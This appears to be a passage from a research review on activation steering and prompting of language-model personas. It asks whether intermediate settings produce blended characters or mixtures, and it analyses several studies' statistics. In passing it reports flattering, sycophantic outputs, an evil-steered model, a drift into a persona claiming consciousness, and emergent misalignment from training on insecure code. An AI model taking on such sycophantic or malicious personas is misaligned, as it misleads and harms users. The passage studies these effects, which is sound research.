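In conversations, persona readings are meaningful only for some tokens. Beckmann and Butlin studied the conversation in which Qwen 3 32B drifts from its usual Assistant persona to one that claims to be conscious. They measured the model's activations along the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. They did not intervene in the first of two runs, but in the second they pushed the activations back towards the Assistant whenever they strayed too far, only while the model was writing.

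The two runs diverged during the model's own turns, as intended, but their readings were nearly identical during the user's turns, even though the model had been writing as different personas. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses this direction to represent the user while it reads the user's words. Averaging the readings over a whole conversation would therefore mix the model's persona with its representation of the user, and an apparent return to an intermediate value between the model's turns is not evidence of a blend.

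In their second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin studied how the persona comes back when the model starts writing again. A model stores some of the numbers it computes for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. The researchers shifted these stored activations by about 15% towards the Assistant in layers 32 to 47, but only for tokens the model had written. This was the edit that changed all ten of the model's self-descriptions. They also asked the model 12 other questions about experience, morality and safety, ten times each. The average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (the Assistant) to 9 (the conscious persona).

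They describe both experiments as preliminary, and each used one model and one conversation. The second still matters for resampling, because the same text led to different personas depending on the activations stored with it. A researcher who cuts a steered response and resamples the rest must therefore also steer the model while it reprocesses the text before the cut. Otherwise the continuations may come from a different persona only because the stored activations have changed.

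### Responses that correct themselves midway

A response can also change course after it seems to have settled. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down. Then, with the steering still on, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability. A judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

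Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The other four models, all smaller, did so in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. Restarts were most common at intermediate steering strengths, because weak steering caused little trouble and strong steering left the model unable to write coherently.

Much of this behaviour seems to come from the text itself, since off-topic words are evidently enough to prompt a restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic response, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. Steering also makes recovery harder, as corrections succeeded about 95% of the time without it and about 50% with it.

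Recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement in how well the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The rest of the improvement might come from the wording of the correction or from some process inside the model.

These experiments steered models towards irrelevant topics rather than personas. A model may have less reason to break off from a persona, because a flattering answer to a question about a novel is still an answer, whereas a paragraph about body positions is plainly a mistake in an answer about probability. Zeng and colleagues studied a closer case, an evil-steered model whose reasoning sometimes turned back towards its safety policy and ended in a refusal.

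The 3.8% also counts only restarts that the model announces. McKenzie and colleagues also tried a judge that looked for gradual returns to the topic, but it scored too high, giving its highest-rated examples an average of 8.2 when human raters gave them 3.3. A slow drift from one persona to another would probably be just as hard for an automatic judge to score, so researchers looking for one should have people read a sample of the responses.

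## What experiments with intermediate steering have found

Most steering studies publish averages, and a mixture and a blend can have the same average. Their transcripts and a few individual scores are more informative. Halfway steering can produce either incoherent answers or a convincing intermediate character, depending on the path the steering takes through the model's activations. Some results look like mixtures, but none of the experiments below clearly demonstrates one.

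### Straight and curved paths between personas

The most direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who steered three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from one persona towards another. To map the personas, they gave each model descriptions of about 2,000 roles, roughly 1,500 invented people and 500 literary characters, and for each role asked it 40 questions about concrete situations. A persona's position on the map is the model's average activation when answering in that role, minus its average activation with no role.

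They then compared two main ways of getting from persona A to persona B. The straight path averages the two positions, so its halfway point is (A + B)/2, and it may cross a region that none of the 2,000 descriptions reaches. For the curved path, they linked each persona to its nearest neighbours, found the shortest route from A to B along those links, and smoothed it.

Xu and colleagues tested 200 pairs of personas, with at least 20 dialogue turns at each of ten points along each path. Their coherence score is the average similarity between the responses at a point, measured using a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The table gives the scores for the 50 pairs whose two paths differ most.

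| Path | Persona A | One quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | Persona B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Curved | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The choice of path made little difference for pairs whose paths nearly coincide. In Llama-3.1-8B, those pairs scored an average of 0.68 on the straight path and 0.70 on the curved one.

One pair with very different paths was a pediatrician who avoids conflict and a trial lawyer who thrives on it. The model had to describe how it would respond to a colleague who had criticised its work in front of the team. Halfway along the straight path, it wrote "I would both appreciate and challenge the criticism". It then called feedback valuable and strongly disagreed, without separating the points it accepted from those it rejected. Halfway along the curved path, it wrote that it would calmly acknowledge the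 valid points and ask to meet later to present its side "with supporting evidence".

The second answer sounds like one measured professional, and the answers on either side of it fit the same progression. Closer to the pediatrician, the model asks for the specific points and promises a thorough reply. Closer to the lawyer, it disagrees openly and goes through the evidence without personal criticism. On the straight path, the answers at both of those points break off mid-sentence and change stance.

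These transcripts were selected, and the coherence scores can't show whether they are typical. The scores compare different responses, so they would also fall if half the responses came wholly from the pediatrician and half wholly from the lawyer. With ten turns from each persona, 100 of the 190 pairs of turns would pair the pediatrician with the lawyer. If similarity were 0.72 between turns by the same persona and about 0.17 between turns by different personas, the average would be 0.43, even with no conflict inside any response.

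A similarity of 0.17 seems low for two people answering the same questions, so a mixture is probably not the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues could check this by comparing the responses at one end of each path with those at the other. The score could also miss a mixture if each conversation kept one persona from its first turn onward, because its turns would then all be alike.

Human ratings also suggest that the straight path produces incoherent text. Three psychology students rated 100 dialogues from 1 to 5 for whether the persona felt like "a coherent, real person". The curved path averaged 3.91 and the straight path 3.18 for the pairs whose paths differ most, compared with 3.72 and 3.65 for pairs whose paths nearly coincide. Raters would notice conflicting stances within a response, but a change of persona between turns could also lower the rating.

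Xu and colleagues also measured the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) along each path and counted how often a trait's score moved towards persona B's from one point to the next. For the same type of pair in Llama-3.1-8B, it did so in 52% of cases on the straight path and 69% on the curved one. If the straight path produced a mixture that shifted steadily from A to B, its mean scores should have moved towards B's at nearly every step. The 52% rate looks more like incoherence, though noise and traits on which the two personas barely differ would also push it towards 50%.

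### Asking for a particular mean score

Jin and colleagues looked for the steering strength that would produce a chosen mean score. They used a small trained network, rather than a fixed steering vector, to shift the model's activation in a direction that depends on the trait's description and the activation itself. For each trait, they measured the mean score at 13 strengths on ten questions, fitted a rising curve, and read off the strengths that should give means of 20, 40, 60 and 80. They then tested those strengths on ten new questions, with ten responses to each.

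For sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, the four requests gave means of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across seven traits, 20 of the 28 requests were within the fitted range, and the average miss on those was about 6 points. The method controls the mean fairly well.

The researchers acknowledge that individual responses can be far from the requested mean. In one example, a user tells a version of Llama-3.1-8B that smartphones have made people worse at coping with boredom and solitude. With the requested mean set to 40, the answer begins "I couldn't agree more with your insightful observation" and scores 83.4, although the 100 responses at that setting average 38.1. The answers to the same question score 85.9 at a setting of 60 and 84.3 at 80, so the model was about as flattering on this question at 40 as at the higher settings.

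Another example looks more like a blend. When a user suggests that modern architecture lacks charm, Qwen3-8B calls the question "a nuanced one" at a request of 20 (scored 0). At 40 it praises the question and says it understands why people feel that way (26.6), and at 60 and 80 it agrees with growing enthusiasm (78.4 and 84.0).

Jin and colleagues print 11 example responses with a requested trait level of 40 or 60, covering four traits and three models. None scores between 37 and 69, where most should fall if each response showed the trait to the requested degree. This is only weak evidence of a mixture across responses, because the researchers chose the examples for readability and the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, tends to give extreme scores.

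The network's training makes a mixture plausible. It used only responses that scored at least 50 for the trait, and kept the same response as the target while varying the strength, so the network never learned to pair a low strength with mild flattery. Weak steering might make strongly flattering answers less common without making each one milder, but it might also make every answer milder.

The full set of individual scores could show which of these happened. Suppose that, on the setting with a mean of 38.1, ordinary answers score about 5 and flattering ones about 85. There are three simple ways to get that mean from ten responses to each of ten questions:

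- **A mixture on every question.** About four of the ten responses to each question score 85, and the rest score 5.
- **A persona that depends on the question.** All ten responses score 85 on about four of the questions and 5 on the others.
- **A blend.** Nearly all 100 responses score around 38.

Ten responses per question would be enough to tell these apart. If each response had a 41% chance of being flattering, all ten responses to a question would match only about once in 200 questions. Someone would still have to read any middling responses to rule out alternation, which the coherence score might not reveal. That score, which was between 88.9 and 92.9 out of 100 for the four sycophancy settings in Qwen3-8B, measures whether a response is intelligible, and an intelligible response can still contradict itself.

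### Superimposing two film directors

In *Creative Collision*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) combined steering vectors for the film directors Steven Spielberg, whose films tend towards hope and redemption, and Martin Scorsese, whose films are darker and more morally ambiguous. They made each vector from 100 short passages about the director's films, scaled the vectors to equal length, and added them in five proportions, from all Spielberg to all Scorsese. A 14-billion-parameter model then wrote 50 short scenes about a moral choice at each proportion and at each of four steering strengths.

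A classifier estimated the probability that each scene was in Spielberg's style. The average was close to 1 for every mix up to half Scorsese, and 0.97 at three quarters Scorsese. The even mix had the same average as pure Spielberg, so by this measure it is not an intermediate setting. If the scenes at three quarters Scorsese were a mixture of scenes from the two endpoints, only about 6% would come from the Scorsese endpoint.

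Sahoo and Shenk call this dominance. They suggest that optimistic stories outnumber dark ones in the training data, and that later training reinforces the optimism. But the result may come from the classifier, because even scenes steered entirely toward Scorsese scored 0.49. Either half of those scenes looked like Spielberg's or the classifier couldn't tell whose style they were in. It was trained on only about 60 passages, none written by the model, and might label most of the model's writing Spielberg-like. Scoring some unsteered scenes would test this.

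A second classifier scored each scene's positive and negative moral content separately, from 0 to 1. At one quarter Scorsese, the scores averaged about 0.60 and 0.40 across the four strengths. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that these scenes contain both kinds of moral language and are therefore more complex. But the averages would be the same if 60% of the scenes were wholly uplifting and 40% wholly bleak.

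The positive score rules out a mixture of the two endpoints, because it was near 0 for both pure Spielberg and pure Scorsese. The scenes could still be a mixture of two other kinds of scene. However, the moral scores are hard to reconcile. Pure Scorsese scenes scored almost 1 for negative content and 0 for positive content, yet they averaged about 0 at a strength of 1 on a combined scale from −1 (dark) to 1 (hopeful).

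Most surprisingly, some mixes produced more coherent text at the highest steering strength than pure Spielberg or pure Scorsese did. Sahoo and Shenk measured coherence by perplexity, which is low when the unsteered model predicts a text well. Perplexity was about 28 for pure Spielberg and 20 for pure Scorsese, but only 8 or 9 for the mixes with a quarter or a half of Scorsese.

Much of this probably comes from weaker steering. When two vectors of length 1 point in different directions, their average is shorter than either. If α is Scorsese's share and ρ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), the length of the combined vector is

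√(1 − 2α(1 − α)(1 − ρ))

When ρ is 0.29, the even mix has a length of 0.80, so it steers the model about 20% less strongly than either direction alone. A fair comparison would rescale the combined vector to length 1.

The mixed scenes were not necessarily well written either. At high strengths, their sentences averaged 280 to 305 tokens, longer than the 200-token limit on a whole scene. The two counts must define a token differently, but such long sentences suggest that the model had stopped using full stops. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a scene makes sense, because repetitive text can be very easy to predict.

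Xu and colleagues found the opposite, with the worst scores halfway along the straight path, probably because the two studies measured different things. A sentence such as "I would both appreciate and challenge the criticism" is ordinary English and easy to predict, so perplexity would not reveal the conflict in it. Shorter vectors can't explain Xu and colleagues' result, because a weaker push should disturb the text less.

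### Combining traits at full strength

The method in *BILLY* also averages persona vectors, but does so to make a model more creative. In one example, the model had to redesign a hospital. With an environmentalist's vector, it proposed community gardens, and with a creative professional's vector, it proposed a "Bioluminous Biome" of radiant forests and crystals. With the average of the two, it proposed "Fractal Forests", gardens that grow inside glass domes and bathe visitors in shimmering light.

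This answer seems to blend the two personas, with content from one and style from the other. Both appear in the same idea, rather than in a list that alternates between environmental and artistic ideas. But it is one selected answer, and the main evaluation scored responses for originality and detail, which can't show whether the same character recurs.

Steering with the merged vector moved the activations towards both personas, but this is not further evidence of a blend. Unless two vectors point in strongly opposite directions, adding their average increases the activations' projection onto each at the steered layer, regardless of what the model then writes.

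In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors for the Big Five traits add and scale predictably. At strengths of −1, 0, 1 and 2, the mean outgoing score was 23.2, 45.4, 85.0 and 97.7, and the mean nervous score was 6.6, 13.0, 45.6 and 96.8. Some traits barely changed. Self-interest, for example, reached only 20.8 at a strength of 2, which the researchers attribute to safety training. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors together raised the scores for both extraversion and agreeableness.

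A rise in both averages could come from a mixture in which some responses are outgoing and others compassionate. If both averages are high enough, though, the traits must overlap. No score can exceed 100, so if the judge rates the same responses for both traits, the lower of a response's two scores must average at least

(mean of first trait) + (mean of second trait) − 100

If both traits average 80, the lower of the two scores in each response must average at least 60. Most responses must then show a fair amount of both traits, which rules out a mixture of responses that each show only one. A response could still alternate between the traits, showing them in different sentences. If both traits average 50, the minimum average for the lower score is 0, so the averages don't show whether individual responses combine the traits.

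Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with every possible pair of 19 general traits, using both vectors at the highest strength they had tested. They compared each trait's score with its highest score when steered alone:

| Result | Pairs | What happened to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 64 | Both stayed at 50 or above, and neither fell by more than 20 points |
| Dominant | 67 | One stayed at 50 or above, and the other fell by more than 20 points |
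| Destructive | 40 | Both fell by more than 20 points |

One trait suppressed the other in more than a third of these pairs, so Sahoo and Shenk's dominance result is not unusual. In all 40 destructive pairs, where both traits were lost, the model doesn't strongly show either trait without steering. Constructive pairs are the best candidates for combination blends, particularly those with high averages for both traits, but someone would need to read the responses to confirm that one character could have written them.

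### Choosing statements about extraversion

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* describes a task that could distinguish a mixture from a blend more easily than most tasks can. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to write descriptions and Big Five scores for 406 fictional characters, and found directions in the model's activations that matched the scores. They then steered the model along the extraversion direction and asked it to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten. Five described extraversion, such as "I am the life of the party", and five described introversion, such as "I don't talk a lot".

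A mixture of an extravert and an introvert would produce some lists with only extraverted statements and some with only introverted ones. A moderate character would choose some of each, in combinations that could describe one person. For example, one person might well say both "I make friends easily" and "I don't like to draw attention to myself", but would be much less likely to say both "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot".

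The published curves show only the share of each kind of statement at each strength. A character that became gradually more outgoing would also replace one statement at a time, so the unevenly spaced steps in the curves are not evidence of a sudden change of persona. To distinguish the two cases, the researchers would need to sample many lists at one strength and check which statements appear together.

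The effect of steering also depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added a description of an extraverted character, the model kept choosing extraverted statements at every steering strength. Steering had little visible effect on open-ended answers, such as an account of a difficult decision. A strength that gives an intermediate result on the list of statements may therefore leave the model's usual persona intact elsewhere.

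### When strong steering ruins the text

Steering can also produce a middling trait score only because the text is becoming incoherent. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits and the personas of pirates, vegan advocates and public figures such as Marie Curie. As they increased the steering strength, most trait scores rose and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout, and were close to zero at the highest strengths.

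The same mean trait score can therefore occur at two steering strengths, one before the peak and one after it. Before the peak, a mean of 50 may come from a mixture or a blend. After the peak, it may come from responses that contain fragments of the persona but barely answer the question. Feng and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using a narrow range of strengths where nearly all their scores were still rising or had levelled off.

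Steered responses averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence across all trials, compared with about 88 for responses to prompts that described the persona. Like a mean trait score, this average is ambiguous, because half the responses might be fluent and half gibberish, or all of them might be partly readable. The judge's definition of coherence also covers both logical consistency and fluency, so a low score could reflect broken grammar instead of self-contradiction, and only self-contradiction is evidence that two personas are in conflict.

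Steering worked much better for personality traits than for public figures. Traits received a mean score of 90.8 with steering and 87.9 with prompting on the same model, while public figures received 51.4 with steering and 89.1 with prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a general tendency but is poor at supplying the facts and vocabulary needed to portray a particular person. A middling score for Marie Curie may therefore mean that the model is portraying her badly, not that it is partway between her and its usual persona.

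### What these studies could have detected

None of these studies reports the distribution of individual scores for one question at an intermediate strength. The nearest substitutes are Jin and colleagues' example scores and a few standard deviations. The most suggestive is Zeng and colleagues' standard deviation of 44.42 for evil in gpt-oss-20b, but they measured it at the highest strength they tested. The less restrained model that supplied the vector scored 55.59 ± 41.02 when they only told it to be evil. All-or-nothing answers can evidently occur without steering, so a wide spread at an intermediate strength would need to be compared with the spread at full strength.

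The table lists what each design could detect if the researchers examined individual responses, and what their published results show.

| Study | Could detect | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | All four outcomes, by reading responses from separate conversations | Incoherence or alternation on the straight path and apparent blends on the curved one, in selected transcripts |
| Jin and colleagues | Mixtures and blends from 100 scores per setting, and the other two by reading | Accurate means, with example scores that hint at a mixture |
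| Sahoo and Shenk | All four, by reading and scoring 50 scenes per setting | Spielberg's style at almost every mix, and signs of incoherence at high strengths |
| *BILLY* | Blends and alternation, by reading | One apparent blend |
| Feng and colleagues | Mixtures and blends, from each response's scores on both traits | Higher averages for both traits, which fit either |
| Zeng and colleagues, pairs of traits | Mixtures and blends, from each response's scores on both traits | Both traits survived in 64 pairs, which may include blends |
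| *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* | Mixtures, blends and incoherence, from repeated lists | Stepwise averages, which fit a mixture or a blend |
| Bas and Novak | Incoherence from coherence scores, and the other three by reading | Widespread loss of coherence at high strengths |

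## What experiments with intermediate prompting have found

A prompt rarely describes a character completely, so several characters usually fit it. Sampling may select a different one each time, which would produce a mixture across responses. Results from experiments with example answers closely fit a formula based on this idea, but the one-word answers in these experiments are too short to show an intermediate character. When a prompt instead asks for a specific degree of a trait, a single response can be intermediate, at least in style.

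### Characters in superposition

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. Unlike an actor in a scripted play, who studies one part in advance, a chatbot starts with a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on. They call this range a superposition of characters, meaning a probability distribution over characters who all fit the text so far, rather than a blend of them.

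In one example, a user playing twenty questions asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes-or-no questions. Eventually the user gives up, and the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. This could not happen if the chatbot had picked an object at the start and kept to it.

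Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, ran a stricter version of this test. Four open models hosted the word-guessing game Hangman or played a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, the researchers made copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal the secret. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate that fitted the conversation. The five candidates included the secret the model had revealed. A model passed if it confirmed that secret and rejected the other four candidates. The models passed in only 2% to 26% of runs.

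Sampling alone would give a similar result. A model with a 20% chance of confirming each of five equally likely candidates would pass about 8% of the time and reject all five about 33% of the time. The real models deviated from these rates. The smaller of two OpenAI models usually rejected every candidate, while the larger one often confirmed several in Hangman.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model which sees only the public conversation cannot both leave more than one secret possible and answer reliably as if it had chosen one. If two words fit the conversation, the model's probabilities for its next answer are the same whichever word is supposed to be the secret. Private notes remove the problem, as Shanahan and colleagues had expected. When the model rewrote its notes at every turn, pass rates in Hangman rose to between 76% and 100%. A model could presumably settle on a persona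 too, by describing it in private reasoning that it can still read later.

The analogy with personas is imperfect because a secret object is always one whole object, such as a toaster or a bicycle, while a character can be halfway between a flatterer and a critic. Regenerating a reply can show that the prompt left the character open, but if most of the possible characters are moderate, most replies will be moderate too. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents any of these characters internally.

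The persona selection model applies the same idea to training. On this account, a language model first learns a distribution over characters, and later training supplies evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Characters who would have given the trained answers become more likely. Training on insecure code therefore makes a malicious or sarcastic Assistant more likely, which would explain emergent misalignment. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the wider misbehaviour does not appear.

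After training, a model still has a distribution over Assistant personas, so the prompt and the sampling continue to affect which one answers. Under the persona selection model, this distribution could be concentrated on a helpful persona and a malicious one, or spread over many that differ slightly in how malicious they are.

### Example answers as evidence

In their study of belief dynamics, Bigelow and colleagues expressed a similar idea as a formula. They took their example answers from questionnaires for five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each questionnaire has 1,000 statements. The persona answers "yes" to half of them and "no" to the other half, so a model can't match the persona by always agreeing.

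The researchers put up to 128 of these answers in the prompt and also steered the model towards or away from the persona. Let N be the number of examples and m the steering strength. The formula for the log-odds of the persona's answer is

log-odds = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

and the probability of that answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The number b is the log-odds of the persona with no examples and no steering, and is negative for a persona that the model rarely shows. Each unit of steering adds a to the log-odds. The examples add an amount that depends on γ, and α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the persona's prior probability, and the examples are evidence for the persona.

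Suppose b is −4, a is 2, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the probability of the persona's answer is 0.12 after 4 examples, 0.50 after 16 and 0.98 after 64. The crossover point, where the probability reaches one half, is

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Steering towards the persona at a strength of 1 moves the crossover from 16 examples to 4, while steering away at the same strength moves it to 36. Near the crossover, a few extra examples or a little more steering can change behaviour sharply.

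Bigelow and colleagues tested every combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths. For each combination, they drew 100 random sets of examples, each with a random test question, and averaged the probabilities of the persona's answer. They fitted the formula's four constants to these 725 averages for each persona. In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured averages, and the predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured ones.

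The crossover result is the more impressive of the two because many of the averages are close to 1. The model adopts the personas after relatively few examples, so a formula can get those averages right without predicting where the change happens. The formula also worked well in other models. For crossover points, the correlation was 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-70B, which is much larger, needed only a few examples to match a persona, and the correlation for its averages was again 0.98.

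Very strong steering breaks the pattern, and the probability of the persona's answer drifts towards one half even when the prompt contains many examples. At such strengths, an average of one half is a sign that steering has disrupted the model's answers, so it is not evidence for either a mixture or a blend.

### Does the good fit show a mixture?

The formula relies on several assumptions, so a probability of one half at the crossover point does not show that the model is a psychopath half the time.

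It assumes only two possibilities, the target persona and everything else, so a mildly callous character has no separate place. The experiment never compares this two-way split with a range of characters from kind to ruthless, and Bigelow and colleagues list the restriction to two-way concepts as a limitation. They did get a correlation of 0.96 on a task with three possible labels, classifying financial news using switched labels, but that task still had only two concepts, the normal labels and the switched ones.

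The formula also equates the probability of the persona's answer with the probability of the persona. This would be right if the psychopath always gave the psychopathic answer and the usual Assistant never did. If the Assistant gives it 20% of the time, an overall probability of 0.5 would mean a weight of only 0.375 on the psychopath, since 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. If a third character gives the psychopathic answer to about half the statements, the weight on the psychopath could be zero.

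The S-shaped curve doesn't settle the matter either, because psychologists use the same curve to describe one person. In the Rasch model, a standard tool for designing questionnaires, the probability that someone agrees with a statement is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

where θ is the strength of the person's trait and d is how extreme the statement is. Now imagine that the model always writes as a single character, and that steering and examples gradually make this character more psychopathic. Setting θ to a·m + γ·N^(1−α) and d to −b gives exactly the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. Their data would fit a blend that moves from one persona to the other just as well as a mixture whose weights change.

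A blended persona and a mixture of personas should produce different responses to individual statements. Near the crossover point, a moderately psychopathic character should accept "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want" more readily than a statement about enjoying cruelty. A mixture of the full psychopath and the usual Assistant should give roughly the same odds on every statement where those two firmly disagree. The published averages can't show which occurred because they combine many statements and many sets of examples. An average of 0.5 could also come from prompts that each made one answer nearly certain, with half of them favouring the persona's answer.

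### Asking for a degree

In their steering experiments, Jin and colleagues used the requested score only to set the steering strength and never gave it to the model as text. A prompt can instead state how strongly the model should show a trait.

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) used prompts describing nine levels of each Big Five personality trait. The researchers wrote them by combining 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely". Level 4 of extraversion, slightly below the middle, begins "I'm a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent". They added each description to 50 short biographies, then gave the model a 300-item personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5.

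The scores followed the requested levels closely. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation between the requested level and the score was at least 0.96 for every trait, and the median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest. But each score is an average of separate ratings for about 60 statements, so a score of 3 could come from sixty ratings of 3, or from thirty ratings of 1 and thirty of 5. The researchers also took the most probable rating for each statement instead of sampling one, so the same prompt could not produce different personas on different tries.

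They also had four models write social media posts from the same descriptions. A program rated the personality shown in the posts, and the average rank correlation between its ratings and the requested levels was between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the model. The program rated all the posts for a description together, so a middling rating could come from a mix of very outgoing and very shy posts. In *SAC*, Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) set sixteen traits at five levels in GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they also averaged over questionnaire items. Both studies show that the means were intermediate, but not that single responses were.

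Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* because they compared single responses. They asked three models for arguments, stories and descriptions of data at five levels of humour, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness or formality, with one response per level for each of 75 inputs. GPT-4.1 compared the five responses in pairs, and the researchers ranked them by how often each won. They then calculated the rank correlation between this order and the requested one.

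A mixture of two extremes could not score very high on this test. If every story were either wholly serious or wholly comic, ties within each group would limit the correlation to 0.87 even in the best case, where the two lowest levels are serious and the three highest are comic. If the chance of a comic story instead rose in equal steps from 0% at the lowest level to 100% at the highest, the average correlation would be about 0.75. Both figures would be lower if the judge chose at random between equally funny stories.

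Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B exceeded 0.87 in 31 of their 36 combinations of attribute and task, and four of the five exceptions involved clarity. Gemma reached 1.00 for one attribute in stories. In the 31 combinations above 0.87, the models' single responses must have shown more than two degrees of the attribute. The Llama model exceeded 0.87 in only 3 of 18 combinations, which might be a sign of mixtures but could equally come from poor control or a noisy ranking.

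These results are the best evidence here that a graded prompt can produce intermediate responses, but humour and formality are features of style, and a character involves more than one such feature. A story could also rank in the middle because it alternates between jokes and serious passages. Each level has only one response, so we can't check whether the same moderate character would appear again.

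Control also weakened when a prompt set two attributes at once. Gemma's correlation for clarity in stories fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when the prompt also specified a level of politeness. This suggests that models may struggle with requests for a whole moderate character, which have to set many traits together. However, when Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues prompted models to play people with moderate ADHD, the questionnaire totals were too close together to have come from a mixture of the low and high personas.

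Responses can be in the right order without reaching the requested degree. Five stories, for example, could be correctly ordered from least to most funny and all be only faintly funny. *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (2026) found that models fall well short of the emotional intensity a prompt asks for, even when the requested and expressed intensities correlate well. Wording may be part of the difficulty, since users often rely on vague phrases such as "not that concise". Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, turned such phrases into sliders that adjust token probabilities directly, and found that this gave stronger and better-calibrated control than writing a number into the prompt.

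### Why the wording might decide between a mixture and a blend

An explicit request for a moderate character may tend to produce a blend, while conflicting evidence about who is speaking may tend to produce a mixture. None of these studies tests this hypothesis, but Bayes' rule shows why it is plausible.

Suppose a prompt could come from a flatterer, a critic or a balanced reviewer, all equally likely at first. The flatterer writes gushing reviews 85% of the time, balanced ones 10% and savage ones 5%. The critic writes savage reviews 85% of the time, balanced ones 10% and gushing ones 5%. The balanced reviewer writes balanced reviews 90% of the time, and gushing and savage ones 5% each.

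One prompt describes the speaker as balanced, in words that are 30 times as likely to describe the balanced reviewer as either of the others. This raises the probability that the speaker is the balanced reviewer to 94%. Another prompt contains two earlier reviews by the speaker, one gushing and one savage. The flatterer and the critic would each produce this pair with probability 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425, and the balanced reviewer with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Given these reviews, the speaker has about a 49% chance of being the flatterer, the same chance of being the critic, and a 3% chance of being the balanced reviewer. The table shows what the next review would be like.

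| Prompt | Gushing | Balanced | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a balanced reviewer | 7.5% | 85% | 7.5% |
| Shows one gushing and one savage review | 44% | 12% | 44% |

If gushing reviews score 100 for flattery, balanced ones 50 and savage ones 0, both prompts give a mean of 50, but the description produces mostly blends while the pair of reviews produces mostly a mixture of gushing and savage reviews. A moody reviewer who gushes half the time and is savage the other half would explain the pair even better, since such a reviewer would write it with a probability of 0.25, but would also write reviews at the two extremes.

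Bigelow and colleagues used only example answers that agreed with the target persona. They also derive a more general version of their formula that counts each opposing answer against the persona, but they do not test it on mixed examples. Under this version, ten answers for the persona and ten against would cancel out and leave the model at its starting odds. Testing this prediction would require longer answers.

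The hypothesis could fail in two ways. Given one very positive book review and one very negative one, a model might infer that the speaker is fair-minded and liked only one of the books, and then write a balanced review of the next book. Asked for a "somewhat funny" story, it might write a serious one and add two jokes, which would be closer to alternating between personas than to blending them.

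## What mixtures and blends imply for persona boundaries

One could argue that no sharp line separates one persona from another, because researchers can raise steering strength in steps as small as they like. Whether this argument works depends on what the model produces at intermediate strengths.

### The argument from gradual change

Take the cautious financial adviser, A, the reckless one, B, and the user with $20,000 in savings. Suppose a researcher moves a model from A to B in 1,000 equal steps. The argument has three premises:

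1. The settings form a series of tiny steps from A to B.
2. At each setting, the model shows one character.
3. The characters at neighbouring settings are too alike to be different personas.

There is no sharp boundary between personas. Such a boundary would have two neighbouring settings on opposite sides, making their characters different personas, and Premise 3 rules this out.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but removing all of them does not. If neighbours are always the same persona, then A is also the same persona as B, which is plainly false.

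A blend fits all three premises. Suppose the adviser's recommended stake in the restaurant rises by $20 at each step, from $0 at setting 0 to $20,000 at setting 1,000. Nobody would call the adviser at setting 150, who recommends $3,000, a different persona from the adviser at setting 151, who recommends $3,020.

### Mixtures and gaps

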